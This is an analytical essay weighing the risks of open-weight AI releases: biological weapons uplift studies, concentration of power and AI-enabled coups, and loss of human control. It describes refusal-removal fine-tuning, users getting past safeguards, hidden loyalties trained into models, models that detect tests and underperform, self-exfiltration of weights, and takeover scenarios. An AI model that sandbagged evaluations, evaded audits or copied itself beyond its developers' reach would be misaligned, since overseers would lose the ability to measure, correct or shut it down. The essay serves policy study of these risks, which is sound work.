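The best-known early study was a hackathon that Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Participants pretended that they wanted to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, and made their bad intentions obvious. They questioned two copies of Meta's Llama 2, one of which the researchers had retrained to remove its refusals. Participants found some but not all of the information they would have needed. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were.

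The exercise showed that a model's refusals were easy to remove, but it couldn't show that the model had helped, because no comparable group attempted the same task with only a search engine. The researchers had compiled their own checklist of the necessary information from public sources, so an expert could find it without a chatbot. One of them later agreed that a control group would have made the work more rigorous and that the study didn't establish that the open models of 2023 made non-experts more dangerous, but still expected future models to do so, because they would work like a cheap expert tutor, answering questions at every stage.

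The anonymous blogger 1a3orn thought the problem went well beyond one study. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn followed up the biological citations in the paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, which recommends keeping some highly capable models closed. 1a3orn wanted evidence that a model would provide information people couldn't easily get elsewhere. 1a3orn also wanted evidence that lack of information was a serious obstacle to making a weapon, since controlling textbooks would achieve little if the hard part was getting materials, as it is for a nuclear bomb, which needs refined uranium.

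None of the citations provided good evidence of both. Some led to statements from Anthropic about tests whose data it had not published. Others led to an earlier exercise, also without a control group, in which students questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. 1a3orn objected that no experiment in this chain could have shown open models to be harmless, even if they were.

Several commenters on *Propaganda or Science* accepted that the evidence was weak, but pointed out that Seger and colleagues had explicitly not called existing models too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought the policy paper blurred that difference. Another commenter, who worked in biosecurity, said that researchers often can't publish their most worrying evidence, because a realistic account of how to make a pandemic virus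 would help someone do it. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public unable to check a claim that could justify a law. 1a3orn replied that people who rely on secret evidence should be especially careful with the reasoning they do publish.

Researchers soon began to include control groups. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information relevant to a biological attack.

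### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out that developers usually report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, which is of little use if users can remove the refusals. So they removed the refusals themselves by rewarding the model for complying, then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't have built such a model from scratch.

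OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3, its closed model, that didn't refuse requests. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

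OpenAI has a "High" threshold for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group decided that even the retrained version of gpt-oss fell short of that threshold. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss added minimal risk beyond what open models already posed, which contributed to the decision to release it.

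This was far better evidence than the hackathon, because it covered the model an attacker might make as well as the one OpenAI would publish, and compared both with alternatives. If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated the danger gpt-oss added, since Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same dangerous training. The comparison with o3 may have understated it, because they used a version of o3 without refusals, which measured the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it. If o3's safeguards were stopping some attackers, gpt-oss added more danger than the scores suggest. OpenAI was also treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High by then, so o3 was not its most worrying model.

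Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the release by its own framework, without outside oversight, and against a "moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. If they had made the same comparison, they could have counted gpt-oss among the models already available.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model's exam results don't measure whether a beginner could use its advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts on safe tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

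A statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

| | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
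| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups differed by only one person on the core tasks, too few to show which group did better. The difference in growing cells was larger but could still have been due to chance (P = 0.059). People with AI did get further on average, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

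The models often made mistakes that beginners couldn't recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. People who used the models more were not noticeably better at growing cells.

The trial is evidence against very large effects, but it doesn't show that the models were harmless. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also say that their results shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them will improve.

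In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Nobody had to hide what they were doing. Five people succeeded without AI, which suggests that a determined beginner with a good laboratory can learn some of these skills from the internet. To that extent, the danger already existed, and a model's marginal risk is smaller.

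AI seems to help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so people who learn to use them well may gain even more.

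These results are compatible. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a review of how companies measure such dangers, finds that models provide a lot of information and substantial help with design, but have a small and uncertain effect on the whole process of making a weapon. It also warns that newer models may detect that they are being tested and underperform, which would make such trials understate the danger.

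### What about the models of late 2026?

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says the company treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern producing chemical and biological weapons that already exist, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. Anthropic had put Claude Mythos 5 in the CB-1 category in June. Its system card for that model, *Claude Fable 5*, says that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

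Casper and colleagues cite research that puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Counting from June 2026, an open model would match Mythos 5 between December 2026 and June 2027. This is a rough estimate, since open models need not follow the same path. If the gap has shrunk, as Moonshot's claims for Kimi K3 suggest, an open model may have matched Mythos 5 already.

This inference could be wrong. The gap is an estimate of general ability, and a model can be strong at programming but weak at virology, especially if its developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. Anthropic may also treat a model as having reached the threshold without having shown that the model can help a novice make a weapon, since a company can reasonably take precautions long before anyone has measured a large effect. In 2025 Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because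 it couldn't rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the threshold, according to an online summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Opus 4 was one of the models available to the novices in Hong's trial, and they gained little from it.

If an open model does reach CB-1, its marginal risk will depend heavily on how well closed models' safeguards work. The better they work, the more an equally capable open model will add to the danger. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with extra biological safeguards, and it can ban customers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. The developer of an open model would probably never have known about them. But 89.6% of the participants in Zhang's study said they had little difficulty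 getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

The scientists whom Anthropic blocked are also a reminder that novices aren't the only people to worry about. A trained biologist with a laboratory already has much of what the novices lacked, and may need help with only one or two steps. There are far fewer such people, but each is more likely to succeed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends on whom AI helps most. It adds that most specialised biological design programs are already open and have no guardrails, and that AI agents may soon be able to operate them for people who couldn't use them alone.

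### Are the real barriers physical?

Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center in Washington, thinks people who fear open models misunderstand what makes biological weapons difficult. His essay *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, which gives his own views, not the centre's, lists practical skill, laboratory access, materials and equipment as the hard constraints. Governments and companies can also control purchases, screen orders for synthetic DNA and try to detect an attack. Frank argues that if Congress is worried about biological weapons, it should strengthen those controls directly, because closed models can provide much of the same text and foreign open models will remain available.

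The laboratory trial partly supports Frank. Access to some of the best models of 2025 didn't noticeably help beginners complete the work, even though they didn't have to obtain the materials themselves. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. So the need for practical knowledge may protect us less than experts assumed. The controls that Frank recommends would help against any attacker, with or without AI, but they have to be working before a model makes the remaining steps easy. Özcan and colleagues also call for stricter screening of DNA orders, in addition to limits on model releases.

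Dario Amodei is more worried about what happens after an attack. In Anthropic's July statement, he wrote that a sufficiently capable model might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply covid vaccines. He presented this as an unproven concern to be settled by testing models before release.

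Amodei and Frank are partly talking about different stages. Frank's barriers make it harder to produce a weapon, but they don't slow a contagious virus once it is spreading. At that point physical constraints mostly hurt the defenders. An attacker might need only a small amount of virus, because infected people would spread it. If infections doubled every five days and nobody changed their behaviour, one case would become about a million in 100 days. Meanwhile, the defenders would have to test a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them. A better AI model can speed up the design of a vaccine, but Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and testing it took most of the rest of 2020.

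People can slow an epidemic without a vaccine, for example by isolating the sick or wearing masks. Faster factories and better monitoring for new diseases would narrow the attacker's advantage further. But these require years of public spending, and giving everyone a copy of the same model wouldn't provide them. The equal-arms argument is therefore much weaker for pandemics than for cyberattacks. Whether a particular release is dangerous still depends on how much the model helps an attacker overcome Frank's physical barriers. The evidence so far suggests that models help beginners modestly, and how much they help experts is unknown.

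### From a deadly attack to an existential one

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Covid has killed about 30 million people worldwide. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from open models, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, is based on this kind of event. Neither the letters nor Covid came close to ending civilisation, and humanity also recovered from the influenza of 1918 and the Black Death.

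To threaten humanity's survival, a disease would probably have to reach almost everyone, including isolated communities, and kill most of them before people could protect themselves. It might instead kill enough people to cause a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. Anthrax can't do either because it doesn't spread from person to person. The SecureBio researchers wrote in 2023, in a passage quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's essay, that published research did not yet describe viruses particularly likely to start a new pandemic if released, apart from smallpox, which is very hard to obtain.

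An existential attack would therefore probably require a new agent, or perhaps several released together. Some commenters with a background in biology thought billions of deaths were possible, but they wouldn't explain why in public, so outsiders can't judge how plausible this is. Open weights would matter partly because nobody could stop a second or third group from using the same model after the first attack.

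Anthropic also distinguishes between existing weapons and new ones, with its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. A model that crossed CB-1 would make mass murder easier, but CB-2 is much more relevant to existential risk. Anthropic says its models haven't crossed CB-2, though it found this much less clear with Mythos 5 than before. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, finds that the conclusion depends mostly on trials in which the model failed to give the people working with it expert ideas or sound strategic judgment.

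If open models continue to trail closed ones, a closed model should cross that second threshold first, and the world would have some months' warning before an open model did. The warning would help only if the closed model's developer recognised what the model could do and said so publicly, and the developers of open models were willing to act on it.

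## Is control of AI by a few companies or states the greater danger?

If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, their owners will have it for some months before anyone else does. People who fear a pandemic may welcome those months of warning. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks such a gap in power could itself destroy society. He argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe could cause one.

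### Howard's argument

Howard was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences for their developers. Many of its authors had links to OpenAI or Google. His argument has five steps:

1. A model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people won't use it to do harm.
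2. Regulators who want such a guarantee must keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People who have the whole model can do far more than people who have the service. They can retrain it, study its internal activity and use it to build better models, so their lead grows.
4. The rich and the unscrupulous will get the whole model anyway. Governments and large companies can train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. Others can use bribery, blackmail or theft.
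5. Large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

Howard concludes that restriction would divide the world into "haves" with full models and "have-nots" with only a narrow service. He says licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI progress stalls. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, licensing would help determine who holds it. His argument is therefore aimed at people who expect AI to become that powerful.

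He would rather regulate harmful uses of AI, protect places such as chemical laboratories directly, and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He thinks most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and compares open access to giving everyone education and the vote.

The comparison with voting is weak because one person can't do much damage with a vote. One of the white paper's lead authors recalls asking Howard in a webinar whether he would still publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb. Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. That may be true of most models, but we would still have to decide what to do about one for which it is false. The same author says the paper acknowledged Howard's main points, but agrees that it should have said more about centralisation.

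Howard's argument also has an internal tension. His "haves" include big companies, governments, organised crime, anyone whose friends have a copy, and visitors to sites where hackers share the weights. If all these people have the model, it isn't limited to a small elite, and the more easily weights leak, the less restriction can concentrate power. The disaster he describes requires the weights to leak to a few powerful groups and no further. This could happen, since a spy agency that stole a model would have good reason not to share it, but Howard doesn't show that it is likely.

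### When would concentration be existential?

Concentration of power is an existential risk only if nobody can undo it. A company that swung an election through its chatbot would not meet that standard, nor would a dictatorship in one country, as long as voters, rival countries or the dictator's own soldiers could still resist.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that someone who wants to seize a country today needs many people to cooperate, and that those people can refuse. Their refusal would matter much less if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, or someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopted. A few officials or executives could also gain exclusive use of superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

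The forum post that introduced the work, *AI-enabled coups*, extends this to the whole world. Someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country led in AI, and expand from there. This step from national to global control would most clearly make the danger existential, but it is also the most speculative part of the argument.

Publishing weights would help most against exclusive access, because a small group can't monopolise a model that anyone can download. It would do little against an army of loyal machines, because citizens with open models would pose little threat to a president whose drones obeyed nobody else. Open weights would help auditors look for hidden loyalties, but the AuditBench experiments showed that auditors can easily miss a planted behaviour even with good access.

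Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several groups and having governments buy critical systems from several independent providers. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* also recommends rules that would stop AI systems from assisting a coup, and audits of models, their training data and their training code. None of these measures requires developers to release model weights to the public.

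Open release might even help some plotters. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that strong hacking abilities will eventually reach open models, and that a smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. A coup might begin with such a disruption, though replacing a government is much harder than disrupting it.

### Are there only two choices?

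Howard wanted to spread AI because he feared its owners. In the Hacker News thread that meghan_rain started, chatmasta had offered people only two options: oppose regulation if they feared AI's owners, or accept an authoritarian world government if they feared AI itself.

The first half of this dilemma depends on the assumption that regulation always helps the biggest companies. A user, danaris, replied that regulation is not the same as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Another user, erlend_sh, pointed out that a law could require companies to open their data, code or interfaces.

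A government can also supervise companies while their models stay closed. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, one version of a Massachusetts bill would require independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings. The state's attorney general could sue companies that didn't comply. Someone who distrusts Anthropic could support these rules without wanting it to publish its weights.

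The second half of the dilemma assumes that controlling AI means controlling everyone, but whether it does depends on how many people can build a dangerous model. Howard expected volunteers to pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers, in which case a government would have to monitor computers in people's homes. But Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes models getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. As long as the most powerful models need these data centres, a government can inspect a few large sites and leave home computers alone, though it loses this advantage once the weights are public.

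One person in the thread, nonbirithm, had already rejected both options. nonbirithm feared that a single person with bad values could misuse AI, but wasn't sure about being able to "stomach" worldwide surveillance. nonbirithm wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4 private instead, because the public can hold a large company accountable more easily than it can random hackers.

Giving vetted researchers access to closed models is another option. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez call the choice between unsafe AI and consolidated power a false one. They propose public-interest institutions, permanently funded by governments, industry and philanthropists, whose researchers could study closed models from the inside. They compare this with medicine, where companies develop drugs but outside scientists and regulators help decide whether to approve them. Current arrangements are inadequate,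 they argue, because AI companies still control access.

However, researchers who understand a model can't necessarily stop its owner from abusing it. They would need a regulator with legal powers, and that regulator could become dangerous too. Howard warned that a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, adds that an institution can stop deserving trust when its staff change. His example is Equifax, an American credit agency that leaked the personal data of about half the country and kept its position.

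The June 2026 order against Fable 5 supports both sides. It showed that a government could still make a leading AI company switch off its best models, so such companies were not yet beyond control. But the government gave Anthropic little chance to object, and a worse government could use the same power against a company that refused to help it spy on opponents. Public oversight is a real alternative to chatmasta's two options, but it depends on how well courts and legislatures restrain the overseers.

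Some critics think selective access already gives a company too much power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says that a company controlling access to the best AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". *The Coup That Arrived Early* treats Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model, as the moment when Davidson's warning "became the present". This goes too far, because sharing Mythos left Anthropic with less exclusive control than keeping it in-house would have. Konwinski makes the better complaint, that a private company should not decide alone who gets access.

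### What it takes to run a free model

Open weights can spread power only to people who can use them, and the largest models need expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's launch announcement, confirms that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them in a four-bit format, so each takes up about half a byte:

- 2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.
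- 1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per accelerator = 17.5, which means 18 accelerators.

Accelerators are the specialised chips that run AI models, and they commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory. In theory, 18 would be enough just to hold the model, but the actual download is 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), which requires 20. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing, and Moonshot recommends using at least 64. If each chip cost $25,000, 20 would cost $500,000 and 64 would cost $1.6 million, excluding electricity and the rest of the machine.

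K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each fragment of text, according to Moonshot AI's model card. This greatly reduces calculation, but the next fragment may need different weights, so the computer has to keep all the weights ready.

Most people will therefore pay somebody else to run K3. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven companies offering it through the website OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's price. This spreads power, because a customer turned away by one company can go to another. But Moonshot keeps some control, because its licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with it before using K3 commercially.

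Smaller models are much easier to run on hardware you own. Alpha Insights reports that in January 2026 Alex Cheema ran the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each. It produced 24 tokens (fragments of text) a second, which is fast enough for one person. K3 would need at least four such Macs. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion weights and would fit on three 80-gigabyte accelerators at half a byte per weight. It scored close to two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on one test of software tool use.

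Publishing a model's weights lets a small business own a capable model that nobody can take away, but it doesn't give the business the hardware to run many copies. Even if each copy of K3 needed 20 accelerators, a company with 100,000 accelerators could run 5,000 copies, while the small business might run one. That difference will matter a great deal if AI agents come to do the work of employees or soldiers.

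In a 2016 email quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever suggested that the company become less open. He warned that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". Howard thought secrecy, rather than openness, would favour the rich and unscrupulous. Both could be right, since a large data centre is useful for running either a secret model or a published one.

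### Who makes the next model?

People who download models also depend on whoever trains them. Howard thought hundreds of companies could afford to train a leading model even if the cost rose to $1.3 billion. But Asawa and Gonzalez say the necessary data, staff and computing power are increasingly out of reach, and companies can't be sure of earning their money back on a truly open model. They expect private markets to fund too few such models.

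Chatham House, a London policy institute, published an essay arguing that concentrated power is a fundamental risk of AI and that only wider access can reduce it. The essay acknowledges that creating new models is prohibitively expensive but notes that adapting existing ones costs much less. It describes BLOOM, an open language model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 that more than 1,000 researchers built and released in 2022. BLOOM shows that a public project can produce a large model, though GPT-3 was already two years old by then. The essay recommends that governments invest in public computing centres, which would address a shortage of computing power that free weights can't fix.

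For now, a handful of companies decide whether the public gets the strongest open models. Moonshot said in July that its Kimi models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. Such companies can change their minds, as Mistral did. It started in 2023 as an open-source laboratory, but by early 2024 had decided not to release its Mistral Large model openly. A government could also make the decision for them. Beijing's city government promoted Moonshot's K3 on its website, in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. This doesn't show that the city controls Moonshot, but the company would find it hard to defy an order from the Chinese state to keep its next model private.

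Open weights protect people from losing the AI they already have, but do less to stop them from falling behind the companies with the best new models. If Moonshot stopped releasing models tomorrow, people could keep using its open model K3, and no future ruler could reliably take every copy from them. But K3 would gradually become outdated as those companies moved further ahead.

### The danger of an authoritarian state

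Dario Amodei agrees with Howard that concentrated power could be catastrophic, but he most fears authoritarian governments having it. In Anthropic's July statement, he warns that such a government could build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He calls it "irrelevant" whether that government publishes its models.

A serious objection to openness as a solution to concentrated control is that a government seeking to dominate others has no reason to publish its best military model, and the open models available may not be good enough for others to defend themselves with. Such a government can also download whatever American companies publish and run it in its own data centres. Some states could therefore gain more from open release than their citizens would.

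Amodei's remedies include keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and testing every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. These could slow a hostile government, but none directly limits what an elected president or the head of an American company could do with the world's most powerful model. Testing can show what a model is capable of, but not whether its owner will use it to stay in power. Davidson's argument applies to democracies too, and the natural place to start applying it is the country that leads in AI.

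### Who profits from each answer?

Critics often say that closed developers warn about open models to protect their business. In 2023 the investor Martin Casado told a Senate forum that rules letting a few large companies control AI's future were "among the most dangerous risks for the American people" (Casado, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*). Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture by making it harder for smaller competitors to release them. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario* calls Amodei's conclusions cynical and notes that his company, Anthropic, was seeking a stock market valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

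Amodei admits that barring American businesses from using open models would protect companies like his, but says this was never his goal. He also wants the testing rules to apply to closed models and to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

Anthropic's support for the stricter Massachusetts bill is better evidence of its motives than a denial of self-interest, because the bill would let the state penalise Anthropic. OpenAI endorsed a version without the six-monthly tests or the attorney general's new powers. But even a rule that binds every company can favour a large one, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over far more customers. Sacks mocked Amodei's approach as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that many industries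 thrive despite safety regulation.

The other side has just as much money at stake. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs many AI startups and later signed the July letter. He also wrongly told the senators that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their answers.

Besides Nvidia, the signatories on Microsoft's copy of the letter include the chipmakers AMD and Intel, as well as Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and other companies that rent out computing power. The signatories say that open weights would keep AI's gains from becoming "concentrated in a few hands". Open weights could prevent that concentration among the companies that make models, while making the companies that own the chips and data centres more powerful.

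## Do open releases make it more or less likely that AI escapes human control?

A company or government can use AI to dominate other people only if the AI obeys it, and very capable systems might not. Open releases could make people more likely to lose control of such systems, because they narrow the gap between rival developers, let more people build on a powerful model, and leave copies that nobody can shut down. But they could also make this less likely, because they let outsiders do safety research with the weights and let the public find out sooner what AI can do.

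### A closer race

Nick Bostrom analysed most of these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried most about the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

Suppose the leading team finishes its AI but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. The team can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if its rivals are only weeks behind, stopping means losing the lead, perhaps to somebody who won't bother with the control work. Safety measures that make an AI less useful create the same problem. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a team with a large lead can choose it without falling behind.

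More competitors make restraint harder, since one careless team is enough to cause a disaster. If five teams each had a 90% chance of waiting and decided independently, there would be a 59% chance that all of them waited. With 20 teams, the chance would be 12%.

Bostrom also argued that outside critics may help safety research more than other AI research, because developers can fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, on which tests give quick feedback. Openness might also make the race less intense if developers expect to share in the benefits even when somebody else wins. He tentatively concluded that a closer race was bad for human control and that outside involvement was good for it, but he didn't say which effect was larger.

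Bostrom, though, used "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. A company that publishes only weights gives its rivals much less help with building a better model.

This difference made Scott Alexander less afraid of openness than he was in 2015, when he warned that OpenAI's plan would give each discovery to the least careful developer. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he explains that he and other critics didn't know then how much AI would depend on computing power and training. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a leading developer. Today, he says, people who download a model can "use it but not improve upon it".

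People can fine-tune a downloaded model to give it new abilities. Once a model can do useful AI research, everyone who downloads it can also use it to help build the next one. The argument that open releases speed up the AI race is fairly weak against the open-weight models of the past few years, but it will get stronger as models become better researchers.

Bostrom considered whether a developer could be open at first and close later, which is roughly what OpenAI did. This would avoid most of the danger at the end of the race. But a developer that can stop being open hasn't committed to sharing advanced AI, and preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons to be open.

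### Copies that nobody can shut down

Researchers often count a model's ability to copy its own weights out of the developer's computers as dangerous. When a developer publishes the weights, copies leave those computers without the model needing that ability. If someone later found that the model was secretly working against its users, nobody could recall it, and a few people might want to run it for that reason.

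*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticises well-known takeover stories for imagining only operators who broadly want to keep the present international order. It expects other operators to deliberately give up control of their AI agents, or to run them without safeguards in financial markets and cyberattacks. Its example is ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT achieved nothing. It ran on OpenAI's closed service, so people can create such agents without open weights, but OpenAI could have cut off its access.

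Hardware gives some protection for now, because a runaway copy of Kimi K3 would be too big to hide on a home computer. It would have to rent or steal space in a data centre, where somebody might notice.

OpenAI's Sam Altman once hoped that many AIs in many hands would keep any single one in check. Bostrom doubted this, because having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in humanity's interests. Our ancestors competed fiercely with one another, but this didn't protect the other human species they lived alongside. AIs built from the same template may also share the same flaw, and openness encourages developers to reuse one another's work. This is a particular problem with open weights, since thousands of products can be built from one file. If the original model has a hidden fault, an AI meant to catch a misbehaving agent may share it.

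Concordia AI's researchers found no substantial evidence that open weights increase the risk of losing control of AI. This is mildly reassuring about the models released so far, but much less so about a model that could keep itself running without human help.

### How far behind are open models?

How much a release matters depends partly on the capability gap, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The research group Epoch AI measures the gap with its own index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), each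 estimate the gap in hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would take.

| What the estimate compares | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
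| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October 2026 |

The gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, then drops suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared.

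The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so private tests may be a better guide to real ability.

Several measures suggest that the gap has narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked near 10 months in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. AISI found a gap in hacking of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its latest estimate is 4 to 7 months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general gap of about 3 months in October 2025 and slightly more in 2026.

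Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends may well not continue, because following a leader is easier than overtaking one, especially for developers who learn from the leader's outputs.

All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead is longer. If the companies keep quiet about those models, the rest of the world gets no warning during that extra time.

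### Would six months be enough?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander says he thinks closed models' lead makes a takeover by open models less worrying. Closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years, he says, and will probably remain so. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human aims, so the big companies have no solution for hobbyists with open models to undermine. If the companies find one, their well-behaved AIs will have six months to warn people, prepare and plan before dangerous open models arrive. Even after that, he expects the defenders to have the advantage.

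Six months is a reasonable estimate of the gap in hacking, but about twice the current gap in general ability. At the present rate of progress, it is also a modest lead. At Mozilla's doubling time for closed models, a model six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.1 times as long, and one three months ahead could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. Two points support Alexander. The defenders would probably have far more computing power, because the leading companies own or rent most of the big data centres. And if AI greatly speeds up AI research, six months could become a much larger lead in ability.

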